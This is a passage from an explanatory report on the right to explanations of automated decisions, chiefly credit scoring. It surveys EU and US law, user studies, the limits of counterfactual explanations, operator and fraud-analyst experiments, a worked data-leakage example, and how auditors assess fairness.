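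The Court rejected an Austrian provision that denied access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. EU law requires a data protection authority or court to weigh the interests in each case, so a member state can't fix the result in advance. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must therefore give the material to the authority or court, which decides whether the affected person may see all or part of it. It should not withhold everything.

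CK still has no easy way to check what D&B tells her. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be detailed enough for her to verify that the decision was based on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that the explanation must describe what the organisation actually did, but it did not adopt the expert's list, which would have let her recalculate the score. She would probably need an authority or a court to check D&B's account. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply compliant information.

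### Explanation rights beyond the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover a decision in which a clerk actually weighs the score against other information. Article 86 of the EU AI Act can, because it applies when a deploying organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, such as one used for credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

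Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, where the new Consumer Credit Directive provides a right to an explanation. But "to the extent" suggests that Article 86 could still fill any gaps. Loans secured on a home, such as applicant 1272's, fall outside the directive. A job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after reading a software ranking may also have no other EU right to an explanation.

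The start date of Article 86 is open to dispute. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the EU's recent amendments did not change it. Those amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. For systems on the Act's list, the amended *Article 113* moves the start of Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. However, the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections. An organisation could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so the right cannot apply before then.

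A refused borrower will usually do better with Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026 and covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. On request, the lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The borrower can also express her view and ask for a review. Because this is a directive, she will rely on the national law that implements it.

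Górski finds the content of this right vague. A bank could read "logic" as anything from a notice that it used AI to a full set of formulas. Courts have interpreted the similar words in the GDPR differently. In 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal required only a global explanation, meaning the overall weights that apply across all cases. That is hard to reconcile with the later judgment in CK's case, which is about how an organisation used one person's data to reach a specific result.

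In the United States, the duty to explain a refusal of credit dates from the 1970s and applies whether or not the decision is automated. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons, which the lender either includes in its adverse action notice or provides on request. Under the regulation that implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The statement is in effect a feature attribution without numbers, and sometimes without direction, because the commentary lets a lender name a factor without saying how it counted against the applicant. For example, a notice can say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

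A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, is more useful for finding errors. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the lender must name the credit bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute anything inaccurate in it.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 on how the duty to give reasons applies to complex models. It told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from this duty, and that they could not pick the nearest reason from a sample checklist if it didn't reflect the real one. The agency withdrew this guidance in May 2025. The statute and the regulation remain in force, so lenders must still give the same specific reasons, but they have less official guidance on what counts as specific when a model uses hundreds of inputs.

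| Law | When it applies | Who explains | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decision with significant effects | The organisation responsible for the processing, which may be a scoring company | The procedure and principles applied to her data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on a listed high-risk system, where no other EU right covers it | Deploying organisation | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
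| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessment that involves automated processing | Lender | The logic, risks, significance and effects of the processing |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusal of credit, automated or not | Lender | The specific principal reasons |

Colorado tried to go beyond reasons in a 2024 act, SB 24-205, which provided for a statement of the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data and an appeal. The legislature postponed that act and later passed SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027, so the earlier act is not a guide to what the newer one requires. California's rules on automated decisions will apply from the same day, according to Rijo. The UK, by contrast, has relaxed its rules, and since February 2026 it has permitted most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards.

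### What affected people ask, and what they understand

These laws all rest on assumptions about what an affected person wants to know. To investigate this, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI and let each of them ask about one of two systems. One was an algorithm that Austria's public employment agency had planned to use to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The other was a wristband that monitors older people and raises an alarm if they fall. Nine participants were job counsellors or health workers, who would have operated the systems. The rest were mainly job-seekers and retired people.

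Each participant had to vote on whether to adopt the system. Before voting, they could question the researcher in two 15-minute periods. In the first period they asked whatever came to mind, and in the second they also had a list of typical questions that earlier researchers had collected from AI practitioners.

| Subject | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 187 | Which features does it consider? What mistakes does it make? |
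| System usage | 89 | How does it fit into existing procedures? |
| System context | 69 | Why introduce it? Is it right to do so? |
| Data | 43 | Where do the data come from? Are they safe? |

Participants were probably less interested in technical matters than the totals suggest. They asked many of the questions about specifications, and most of those about data, only after seeing the list. But they raised some technical questions unprompted. Of the 31 questions about which inputs a system considers and why, 28 concerned the employment algorithm, and participants asked most of them before they saw the list. They also asked about errors and limitations unprompted. Several wanted to know how the algorithm would handle their own case.

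People's questions also depended on how risky they thought the system was. Those who thought it risky asked more about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. One job-seeker wanted to know whether there was a right of appeal. A list of inputs or a counterfactual would not answer that question, or explain why an agency wanted to score someone.

After the answers, self-rated understanding on a five-point scale rose for only four participants, fell for six and stayed the same for 13 (one did not complete the second rating). "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it," said one of the six. A fall like this may be a good sign if the person had overestimated what she knew. Confidence in the vote rose for nine participants, but the increases didn't track understanding. An organisation that surveys its customers after explaining a decision could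 therefore find them more confident even if they understand no more than before. Some participants also felt that something was missing but couldn't say what, which is a problem for any right that depends on the person asking for an explanation.

*On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment on how to deliver an explanation. Thirty people saw a flowchart of the same employment algorithm, which followed a fictional job-seeker called Hannah. The algorithm compared her with a standard group of young men with secondary schooling, added up weights for her attributes, turned the total into a percentage chance of finding work, and rated her chances as high, medium or low. An employee then confirmed or corrected the result. Ten participants read comments on the chart, ten had the researcher talk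 them through it, and ten clicked through an interactive version.

Participants then judged whether decisions about other job-seekers were fair, and explained in their own words how the algorithm would treat a case. The researchers looked for six signs of understanding in the answers, such as the ability to explain, take a critical perspective or reflect on one's own beliefs. The group with written comments had more and deeper difficulties than the other two. Those who had a conversation spoke more, and more often related the algorithm to their own lives. Only one of the 20 people in the other groups would have preferred text. Everyone could comment on whether the decisions were fair, but those who struggled to understand gave much less detailed reasons.

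This was a small, qualitative study. Twenty-two of the participants had university degrees, and all participants had to work from memory, whereas a person holding a letter can reread it. As in the 2024 interviews, none of them was contesting a real decision about themselves. The results are still evidence against relying on a letter alone, which is how most refused applicants hear from a lender. The right to human intervention in Article 22 may help people get an explanation, even if the human doesn't change the decision.

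### What a counterfactual can hide

Counterfactual explanations are short and easy to follow, and they now have some support from the Court of Justice. Huang and Grote argue that they are much better at recourse than at exposing what went wrong. In their hypothetical example, a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The ratio is wrong, perhaps due to a clerical error, outdated records or a faulty formula.

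A true counterfactual could mislead Aisha. Suppose the bank's limit is 40%. She earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,750 towards her debts, so her real ratio is 35%. But the bank's file still includes a loan she has repaid, which raises the payments to $2,500 and the ratio to 50%. If the bank tells her that it would have approved a ratio of 40%, she can work out her own and see that something is wrong. The bank could instead tell her that it would have approved her if she had earned $1,250 more a month. This is true of the system, since $2,500 is 40% of $6,250, but it would send her looking for a better-paid job to cover a debt she has already repaid.

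An error can be anywhere in an applicant's file, and the usual search for a small change that would reverse the decision is no more likely to pick the counterfactual that reveals it. Applicant 1272 could have checked the three recorded values given in the explanation, but a mistake in any of the other 20 inputs would have gone unnoticed. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply ask applicants to confirm that their records are correct and up to date.

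That works for a wrong record, but not always for a wrong calculation. Suppose Aisha's file is accurate, but the software divides by her take-home pay of $3,500 when the bank means to use her income before tax. The ratio is again 50%. She could confirm every figure in her file and still miss the error unless the bank also showed her the ratio it had calculated.

Counterfactuals do better with discrimination, though a single one is rarely enough. Huang and Grote describe a job applicant, neither white nor a man, whom a model rejected. The model would still have rejected the applicant if they were only white or only a man, but would have selected them for an interview if they were both. Testing each factor separately would miss this. With n factors that the employer may not use, and one alternative value for each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is 7 for three factors and 1,023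 for ten. Even testing every combination finds nothing if the model never received the applicant's race but did receive a postcode closely correlated with it.

Sometimes the person also has to supply facts missing from the model's data. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, whom a hospital's model classes as at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he weren't vegan. This makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't hold for him. He can use the counterfactual to contest the classification if he knows enough medicine to connect it to his thalassemia.

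Defenders of counterfactuals can reply that people need not rely on one the organisation picked. Huang and Grote make this reply themselves, and propose that affected people be allowed to put several questions of their own to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the law. Aisha could then ask what the model would decide with debt payments of $1,750. If the answer were approval, she would know that the bank's file contained a different figure. An organisation would also find it harder to hide an embarrassing counterfactual behind a harmless one.

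This is a good reply for errors in the data, but not for errors in the calculation. If the software were dividing by the wrong income, Aisha could enter her true figures and get the same wrong refusal. The proposal also requires the organisation to pay case workers and to limit queries, since enough queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Applicants might also use the answers to game the system. Huang and Grote's examples are mostly hypothetical and don't show how often counterfactuals miss real errors. Still, their point about data errors follows from how the method works, and a lender can easily address it by sending the counterfactual together with the recorded and calculated values behind the decision.

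### Whether people are owed a justification instead

Górski objects to technical explanations in general, including counterfactuals. Górski argues that giving consumers the raw results of methods meant for developers creates a "regulatory fiction", in which the lender complies on paper but the borrower learns nothing she can use. In earlier work by Górski and colleagues, even lawyers were unsure how to interpret passages that explanation software had highlighted as important.

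The positive part of the argument rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion (the context of discovery) and the reasons that support it (the context of justification). A judge justifies a decision by setting out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, and isn't expected to describe the brain activity that led to the ruling. A judge who consults an expert can't justify the ruling just by saying that the expert decided it. Górski thinks a bank that consults a scoring system should likewise set out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual rules that apply, then explain how they lead to a refusal.

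Some of the questions participants asked Schmude and colleagues support this. They asked what a system was for, who was responsible for it and whether it was right to use it at all, and a feature attribution answers none of those questions. A justification is also easier to challenge on the merits. An applicant who is told "We refused you because you have moved house three times in two years, which we treat as a sign of unstable income" can answer that she moved for a series of better jobs.

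Someone can, however, write a good justification for a decision after the fact, using reasons that played no part in it. A judge's written reasons are at least the judge's own, but a bank employee who justifies a model's refusal is giving reasons for a result that the model may have reached in some other way. Suppose the model relied heavily on the applicant's postcode, and the letter mentions only her frequent moves. The letter could be well argued and legally sound and still hide what she most needed to know. CK's case shows that this is a practical worry, since D&B's claim of equal weighting was intelligible but apparently did not describe the assessment that led to her being refused the contract. The Court requires the organisation to explain what it "actually applied", so the explanation must match how the decision was made, which takes some technical knowledge of the model.

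Górski accepts that technical explanations can uncover how a system reached its result, and doesn't want to abolish them. The disagreement is mostly about what goes in the letter. Górski is largely right about that, because few borrowers can use a table of weights. But the letter has to give the reasons the system relied on, and somebody with access to the model has to check that it does. This check becomes more important if software writes the letter, because a refused applicant would have little chance of spotting a false reason in fluent text. Górski suggests that large language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools. Because such models can present false information as fact, the proposal adds a layer of logical rules to support them.

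## What operators and developers need explained

An operator may be able to stop a refusal before the letter goes out. When a score is just below the cut-off, she has to decide whether the model got this case wrong. If she lets the refusal stand, she may also have to explain it to the applicant. Developers rarely deal with single applicants. They look for faults that affect many cases, and a strange decision is useful to them mainly as a clue to such a fault.

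### Deciding whether to override

Some arithmetic shows what an explanation has to do for the operator. Suppose the model is wrong in a share e of cases, and the operator overrides a share h of its wrong outputs and a share r of its right ones. If she can only approve or refuse, her overrides correct e × h of all cases and spoil (1 − e) × r. She therefore improves on the model only if

h/r > (1 − e)/e

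The neural network in IBM's tutorial was wrong about 28% of the time, so a loan officer's overrides would improve on its accuracy only if she were more than 2.6 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. If the model were wrong 10% of the time, she would have to be more than nine times as likely. These figures treat both kinds of error as equally costly, which they seldom are. An explanation that makes her more suspicious of every output leads her to override more right outputs as well as more wrong ones. One that makes her more trusting leads her to override fewer of both, which limits the damage if her overrides were doing more harm than good, but at best brings her back to the model's accuracy. To do better than the model, she has to get better at recognising its wrong outputs.

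An explanation for operators can start with the evidence in the file. If the clerk learns that two missed payments lowered the score, she can check whether the applicant really missed them. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, suggests that people look at such evidence selectively. It describes a clinician who would open the explanation only if the predicted risk differed from their own impression. This saves time, but nobody then examines the cases where the clinician and the model make the same mistake.

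She also needs to know how uncertain the output is. A default risk of 30% may come from 2,000 similar borrowers, 600 of whom defaulted, or from ten, three of whom did. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 28% to 32% with 2,000 borrowers and about 11% to 60% with ten, but a feature attribution could look identical in both cases.

The operator has to apply known weaknesses of the system as a whole, such as a poor record with self-employed applicants, to the file in front of her. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested one way of conveying such weaknesses. Non-experts made eight parole decisions alone and 16 with an AI recommendation, and a chart showed them the system's overall bias. As the title indicates, the charts made decisions fairer. But such a chart, like any global explanation, can't settle an individual case.

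Finally, she may know things that the model doesn't, like the branch managers who knew that a medical emergency had caused a customer's bankruptcy. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a small-business lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more to the profits that the AI's recommendations achieved when they collected and used more "soft" information, which doesn't fit easily into a database. The lender's model already used 20,000 variables, according to *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), a presentation of this research. An officer therefore needs to know both what the model includes and what it omits. If the model has already counted an applicant's recent job loss, an officer who refuses the applicant for that reason counts it twice.

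The same evidence can help the operator pass on the reasons for a decision. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* cites studies of pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung's arteries, in which explanations that highlighted individual risk factors helped clinicians explain results to patients. An operator who overrides the system, though, has to give her own reasons.

### What the AI Act requires

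Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the deploying organisation to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

Under Article 14, developers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

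Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep its logs and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. For systems on the Act's high-risk list, all three articles are postponed to 2 December 2027.

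These duties cover known weaknesses fairly well but do less to explain individual outputs. CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from a European research centre on regulation, criticised the draft Act for not specifically requiring such explanations, which it considered essential for effective oversight. The final Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so an operator could have a thorough manual and still not know why a particular applicant scored 580.

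In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) applied the Act to a system under development for intensive-care wards. When a ward is full and a new patient needs a bed, a coordinator must choose a patient to move elsewhere. Clinicians typically rely on experience and intuition, but the choice sometimes falls to an assistant doctor who has less of both. The system is a neural network trained on patient data from 2017 to 2024. It predicts how much longer each patient will stay in intensive care and their risks of death and readmission, but it doesn't suggest whom to move.

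Hummel and colleagues conclude that the Act's high-risk list covers this system. Its developer would have to meet the technical requirements but could certify compliance without an outside body. The hospital would have to assess the system's effects on patients' fundamental rights before using it, and assign trained staff to oversee it. The Act has no comparable category for the clinician who uses the system, and refers to people in that position in general terms such as "natural persons" and "staff". If the system predicts a two-day stay without giving reasons, these articles give the clinician no right to demand them from the developer.

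The team tried to fill this gap by asking clinicians in a workshop and interviews what they needed, and by following one on a ward round. It then chose a local explanation, a heatmap showing roughly the previous 14 hours of the five measurements that most affected the predicted stay. Red marks readings that lengthened the prediction, and green marks readings that shortened it. A doctor might notice from this that a reassuringly short prediction depends on a heart rate that a drug is temporarily lowering.

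An assistant doctor most needs the help but is probably also the least likely to notice. Hummel and colleagues accept that explanations can show how a prediction came about but not whether it is right. They argue, plausibly, that the heatmap can help the hospital and developer comply with the Act, but they report no test of whether clinicians make better choices with the heatmap.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

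Two studies tested explanations on staff doing their normal work. An online retailer used a model to score card payments for fraud. The retailer automatically approved payments with low scores and rejected those with very high scores. Analysts reviewed most of the rest, so they mostly saw payments with inconclusive scores.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three professional analysts 1,300 such payments, half of them fraudulent. For 200 payments the analysts saw only the transaction data, and for another 200 they also saw the model's score. For the remaining 900 they saw the data, the score and a feature attribution, which came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter for 300 payments each. Each attribution listed the six inputs that had moved the score most.

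The analysts were right 62% of the time with the data alone, 51% with the score and between 56.5% and 59.7% with the explanations. The score left them barely more accurate than random guessing, which would have been right 50% of the time, but it cut their average decision time from 60 seconds to 45. The explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone wasn't statistically significant. LIME's explanations were also repetitive. One input appeared in 90% of them, so it probably did little to help analysts tell one payment from another.

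*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts in a more realistic setting. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's actual review queue, and analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as in their normal work. Each condition had 500 payments. In one new condition, the "explanation" listed random inputs, and in another it listed plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the payment's timestamp.

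The researchers also changed the main measure of success from accuracy to money. With the values they chose after consulting the analysts, approving an honest payment is worth four times its amount, because the customer is likely to return. Refusing one loses 0.8 times the amount, and approving a fraud loses three times the amount. The share of money lost is then

(0.8 × honest payments refused + 3 × frauds approved) / (4 × all honest payments)

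with everything measured in dollars.

| What the analysts saw | Money lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
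| With irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of performance here. Someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any row, but would lose about 13% of the money if fraudulent and honest payments were similar in size.

This time the score improved accuracy and saved 28 seconds. About 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations, because the times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated payment. Compared with the score alone, none of the real explanations significantly changed accuracy or the money lost, but SHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower. The share of frauds caught fell from 49% to 38%, but each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the drop is roughly eight cases and could be chance.

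The explanations made analysts feel more certain. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% of the time with LIME, but they escalated about as often either way. They rated the information in the random and irrelevant explanations much lower, but performed about as well with them.

Only three analysts took part, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the comparison. The second study is still the better guide to the retailer's work, because the first study's artificial 50% fraud rate may have misled analysts who expected far fewer frauds. In interviews, the analysts asked for things that six weighted inputs don't provide. They wanted explanations they could easily check against the rest of the transaction and their team's usual practice, and a record of how accurate past explanations had been.

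### Better decisions or more reliance

Later research mostly agrees with the second fraud study. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. It measured effects as standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' averages by the spread between individuals. People given AI predictions and explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52, but outperformed people given only the predictions by just 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person given both would beat a random person given only the predictions about 52.5% of the time.

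Even 0.09 may be too high, because the figure was 0.05 and not significant in the studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and example-based explanations. The analysis excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, so its evidence is independent of the fraud studies.

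Medical studies show a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations, but the gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found a decline.

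Averages can hide large differences between operators. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate a foetus's age from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images without help, 65 with a model's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the image with images from the training data. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates, then to 14.3 with the explanations, but the second improvement wasn't significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had copied its estimates.

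After seeing explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nicolson and colleagues could not use age, experience or earlier opinions about AI to predict who would benefit. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, unlike the fraud analysts, whose confidence was a poor predictor of their performance.

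Several experiments suggest that explanations can increase reliance without improving judgement. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model led people to follow the AI's predictions more often but did not meaningfully improve average accuracy. When the explanations were persuasive, fewer people outperformed the AI. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on predicting incomes, which found signs that feature-based explanations made people rely too much on the AI when it was wrong. In the earlier arithmetic, such explanations lower h as well as r.

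However, experts don't always defer to an algorithm's score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions in which a more favourable score barely changed an applicant's chances, even when models disagreed substantially about the applicant. If staff largely ignore a score, explaining it is unlikely to change many decisions.

Explanations have also clearly helped in some cases. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that lay people judged radiology reports more accurately when an explanation accompanied the AI's prediction. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang ran a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Loan evaluators made significantly better decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both a large amount of information and machine-generated explanations, probably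 because they could check the explanations against the extra information. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes another field experiment by Lu, in which loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when the researcher encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations. A lender that wants staff to override the AI usefully may gain more from giving them time and evidence than from adding another chart.

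Staff also need a reason to read explanations. Participants in *Preference for Explainable AI* acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the AI when explanations revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A bank could therefore comply with a rule requiring explanations to be available while paying its staff in a way that discourages them from reading any.

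### Tracing a fault through the data

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews with about 50 people in about 30 organisations. It found that most explanations in use served engineers debugging their own models, and few reached the people the models affected. Three years later, CERRE found that most research on explanations still concentrated on the needs of data scientists.

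Suppose a developer is working on a new model for a lender with records of 10,000 past loans, 1,000 of which ended in default. The model does very well on test data but poorly on new customers. A clerk also reports an odd refusal, in which the largest negative item in the feature attribution was the applicant's 61 months at her address.

One attribution could be a fluke, so the developer plots the effect of this input across all applicants. The curve is almost flat except for a deep dip at exactly 61 months. Nothing about housing or money explains why 61 months would score so differently from 60 or 62, which suggests that the fault is in the data.

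She then counts the training records. About 70 borrowers have 60 months at their address and about 70 have 62, but 870 have 61. Of those 870, 83% defaulted, compared with 3% of everybody else. The lender's data team finds that when a borrower defaulted, staff usually moved the file to a collections system that had no field for time at address. A script later filled these gaps and others, 800 in all, with the average of 61 months, so the model learned to recognise files from collections by that value.

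The test data came from the same records and had the same fault, so the model's test results looked excellent. To confirm that the model uses the false signal, the developer takes new applications with 61 months, changes only that value to 60 and runs them again. A large jump in the scores shows that the value itself affects them.

Marking the gaps as "missing" instead of filling them would not fix the problem, because a missing value would reveal the default just as well. She has to recover the original values or drop the input, then retrain the model and test it on files as they stood on the day of application. Accuracy on the old test data should fall, which is a good sign. She should also list the real applicants whom the lender refused with 61 months at their address, since retraining won't help them.

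### How well developers read explanations

The developer in this example recognized a suspicious curve and went back to the data. Kaur, Nori and colleagues found in *Interpreting Interpretability*, also from 2020, that data scientists often don't. The researchers watched 11 data scientists use two popular explanation tools on income data with planted faults, then surveyed 197 more. In one fault, much like the 61-month dip, the average age replaced some high earners' actual ages. Many participants trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some used the charts to explain away results that should have made them suspicious.

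Better training might fix that, but explanations can also miss a fault altogether. Nicolson and colleagues point to research on how poorly explanations reveal spurious correlations. In a 2022 paper, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image models to rely on false signals they had added, so they knew what the explanations should reveal. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective when the user didn't already know what to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to a false signal that the model wasn't using.

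Loan data are easier in one respect, because a developer can plot each input in turn. But a lender with 20,000 variables can't have somebody study every curve, and a fault that depends on two inputs together may not appear in any of them. Operators can narrow the search if the lender records why they override the model. A developer who read a dozen clerks' notes about good applicants with 61 months at their address would know to plot the curve for time at address first.

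## What auditors and regulators need explained

Auditors and regulators want to know whether a system treats people lawfully and reliably across all its cases. They cannot judge this from one applicant's explanation, and even a full set of refusal letters can mislead them. A lender could refuse hundreds of women and give each a true and lawful reason, such as too much debt, while approving hundreds of men with the same debts. An auditor who read only the refusal letters would not learn that those men were approved.

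### Evidence from many cases

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates by group | Whether one group gets fewer loans | Why |
| Error rates by group | Whether the model misjudges one group more often | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Tests on chosen inputs | Whether changing one input changes the decision | Whether other inputs stand in for it |
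| Documentation | What the developers built, from which data, and how they tested it | Whether the system in use still matches |
| Logs | What the system did and when | Whether it should have done so |

The adverse impact ratio, a common way to compare approval rates, divides a group's approval rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose 1,000 men apply for loans and the lender approves 600, while 500 women apply and it approves 225. The rates are 60% and 45%, so the ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. US employment guidelines from 1978 generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and analysts often apply this "four-fifths rule" to lending. It is only a rule of thumb. If a lender approved 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio would be 0.92, well above 0.8, even though the lender would be refusing women five times as often as men.

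Sample size matters too. In the first example, the gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 20. If the auditor had only 100 men's files and 100 women's, the interval for the same gap would be about 1 to 29, and she could hardly tell a serious disparity from a trivial one.

A low ratio can mean that the model misjudges women or that the women who applied had weaker finances. To tell which, the auditor compares error rates, such as the share of reliable borrowers in each group whom the lender refused. That share is hard to measure because nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. Low-side overrides, where staff approved applicants who scored below the cut-off, offer some evidence, but staff picked those applicants for a reason, so they may not be typical.

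None of these comparisons requires an explanation of the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model. They built 1,650 small artificial classifiers and trained neural networks to estimate, for each classifier, the gap between its average predictions for two groups. Giving the larger networks more queries, up to 100, cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internal calculations cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, since an auditor with enough outputs can calculate the gap from them.

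Checking many groups at once is harder. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that the number of queries needed to learn comparisons among groups grows with the complexity of those comparisons, even when the model's owner is honest.

### How far explanations shorten an audit

Explanations are more useful to an auditor who suspects that a model relies on a particular input. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates how many queries the auditor would need with and without explanations. It assumes that the lender keeps its model secret but answers any query, including an invented application, with a decision and an explanation. It also assumes that the auditor knows the type of model, that the auditor and lender agree on an explanation method beforehand, and that the lender answers honestly.

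Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the model uses postcode. Two applications form a responsive pair if they differ only in postcode but get different decisions. If more than a share ε of all possible pairs are responsive, she must answer "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If none are, she must always answer "no".

Without explanations, an auditor can test pairs at random. If a share ε of pairs are responsive, the chance that m random pairs include no responsive pair is (1 − ε)ᵐ. Suppose ε is 1% and she accepts a chance δ of 5% of finding none. She then needs 0.99ᵐ to be no more than 0.05, which takes 299 pairs, or 598 queries.

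If the model is linear and the explanations are counterfactuals, an auditor needs only one query. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. The counterfactual here is the nearest possible application, by straight-line distance, that would get the opposite decision. The boundary between the two decisions is flat, so the shortest route to it meets it at a right angle, and the model's weights point in that same direction.

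Suppose the weights for income, debt and postcode, all on standardised scales, are 2, −2 and 1, and the invented applicant falls 1.8 points short. The nearest approval then has an income 0.4 higher, debt 0.4 lower and a postcode value 0.2 higher, because 2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.8. These changes are proportional to the weights, so the postcode value changes if and only if the model uses postcode.

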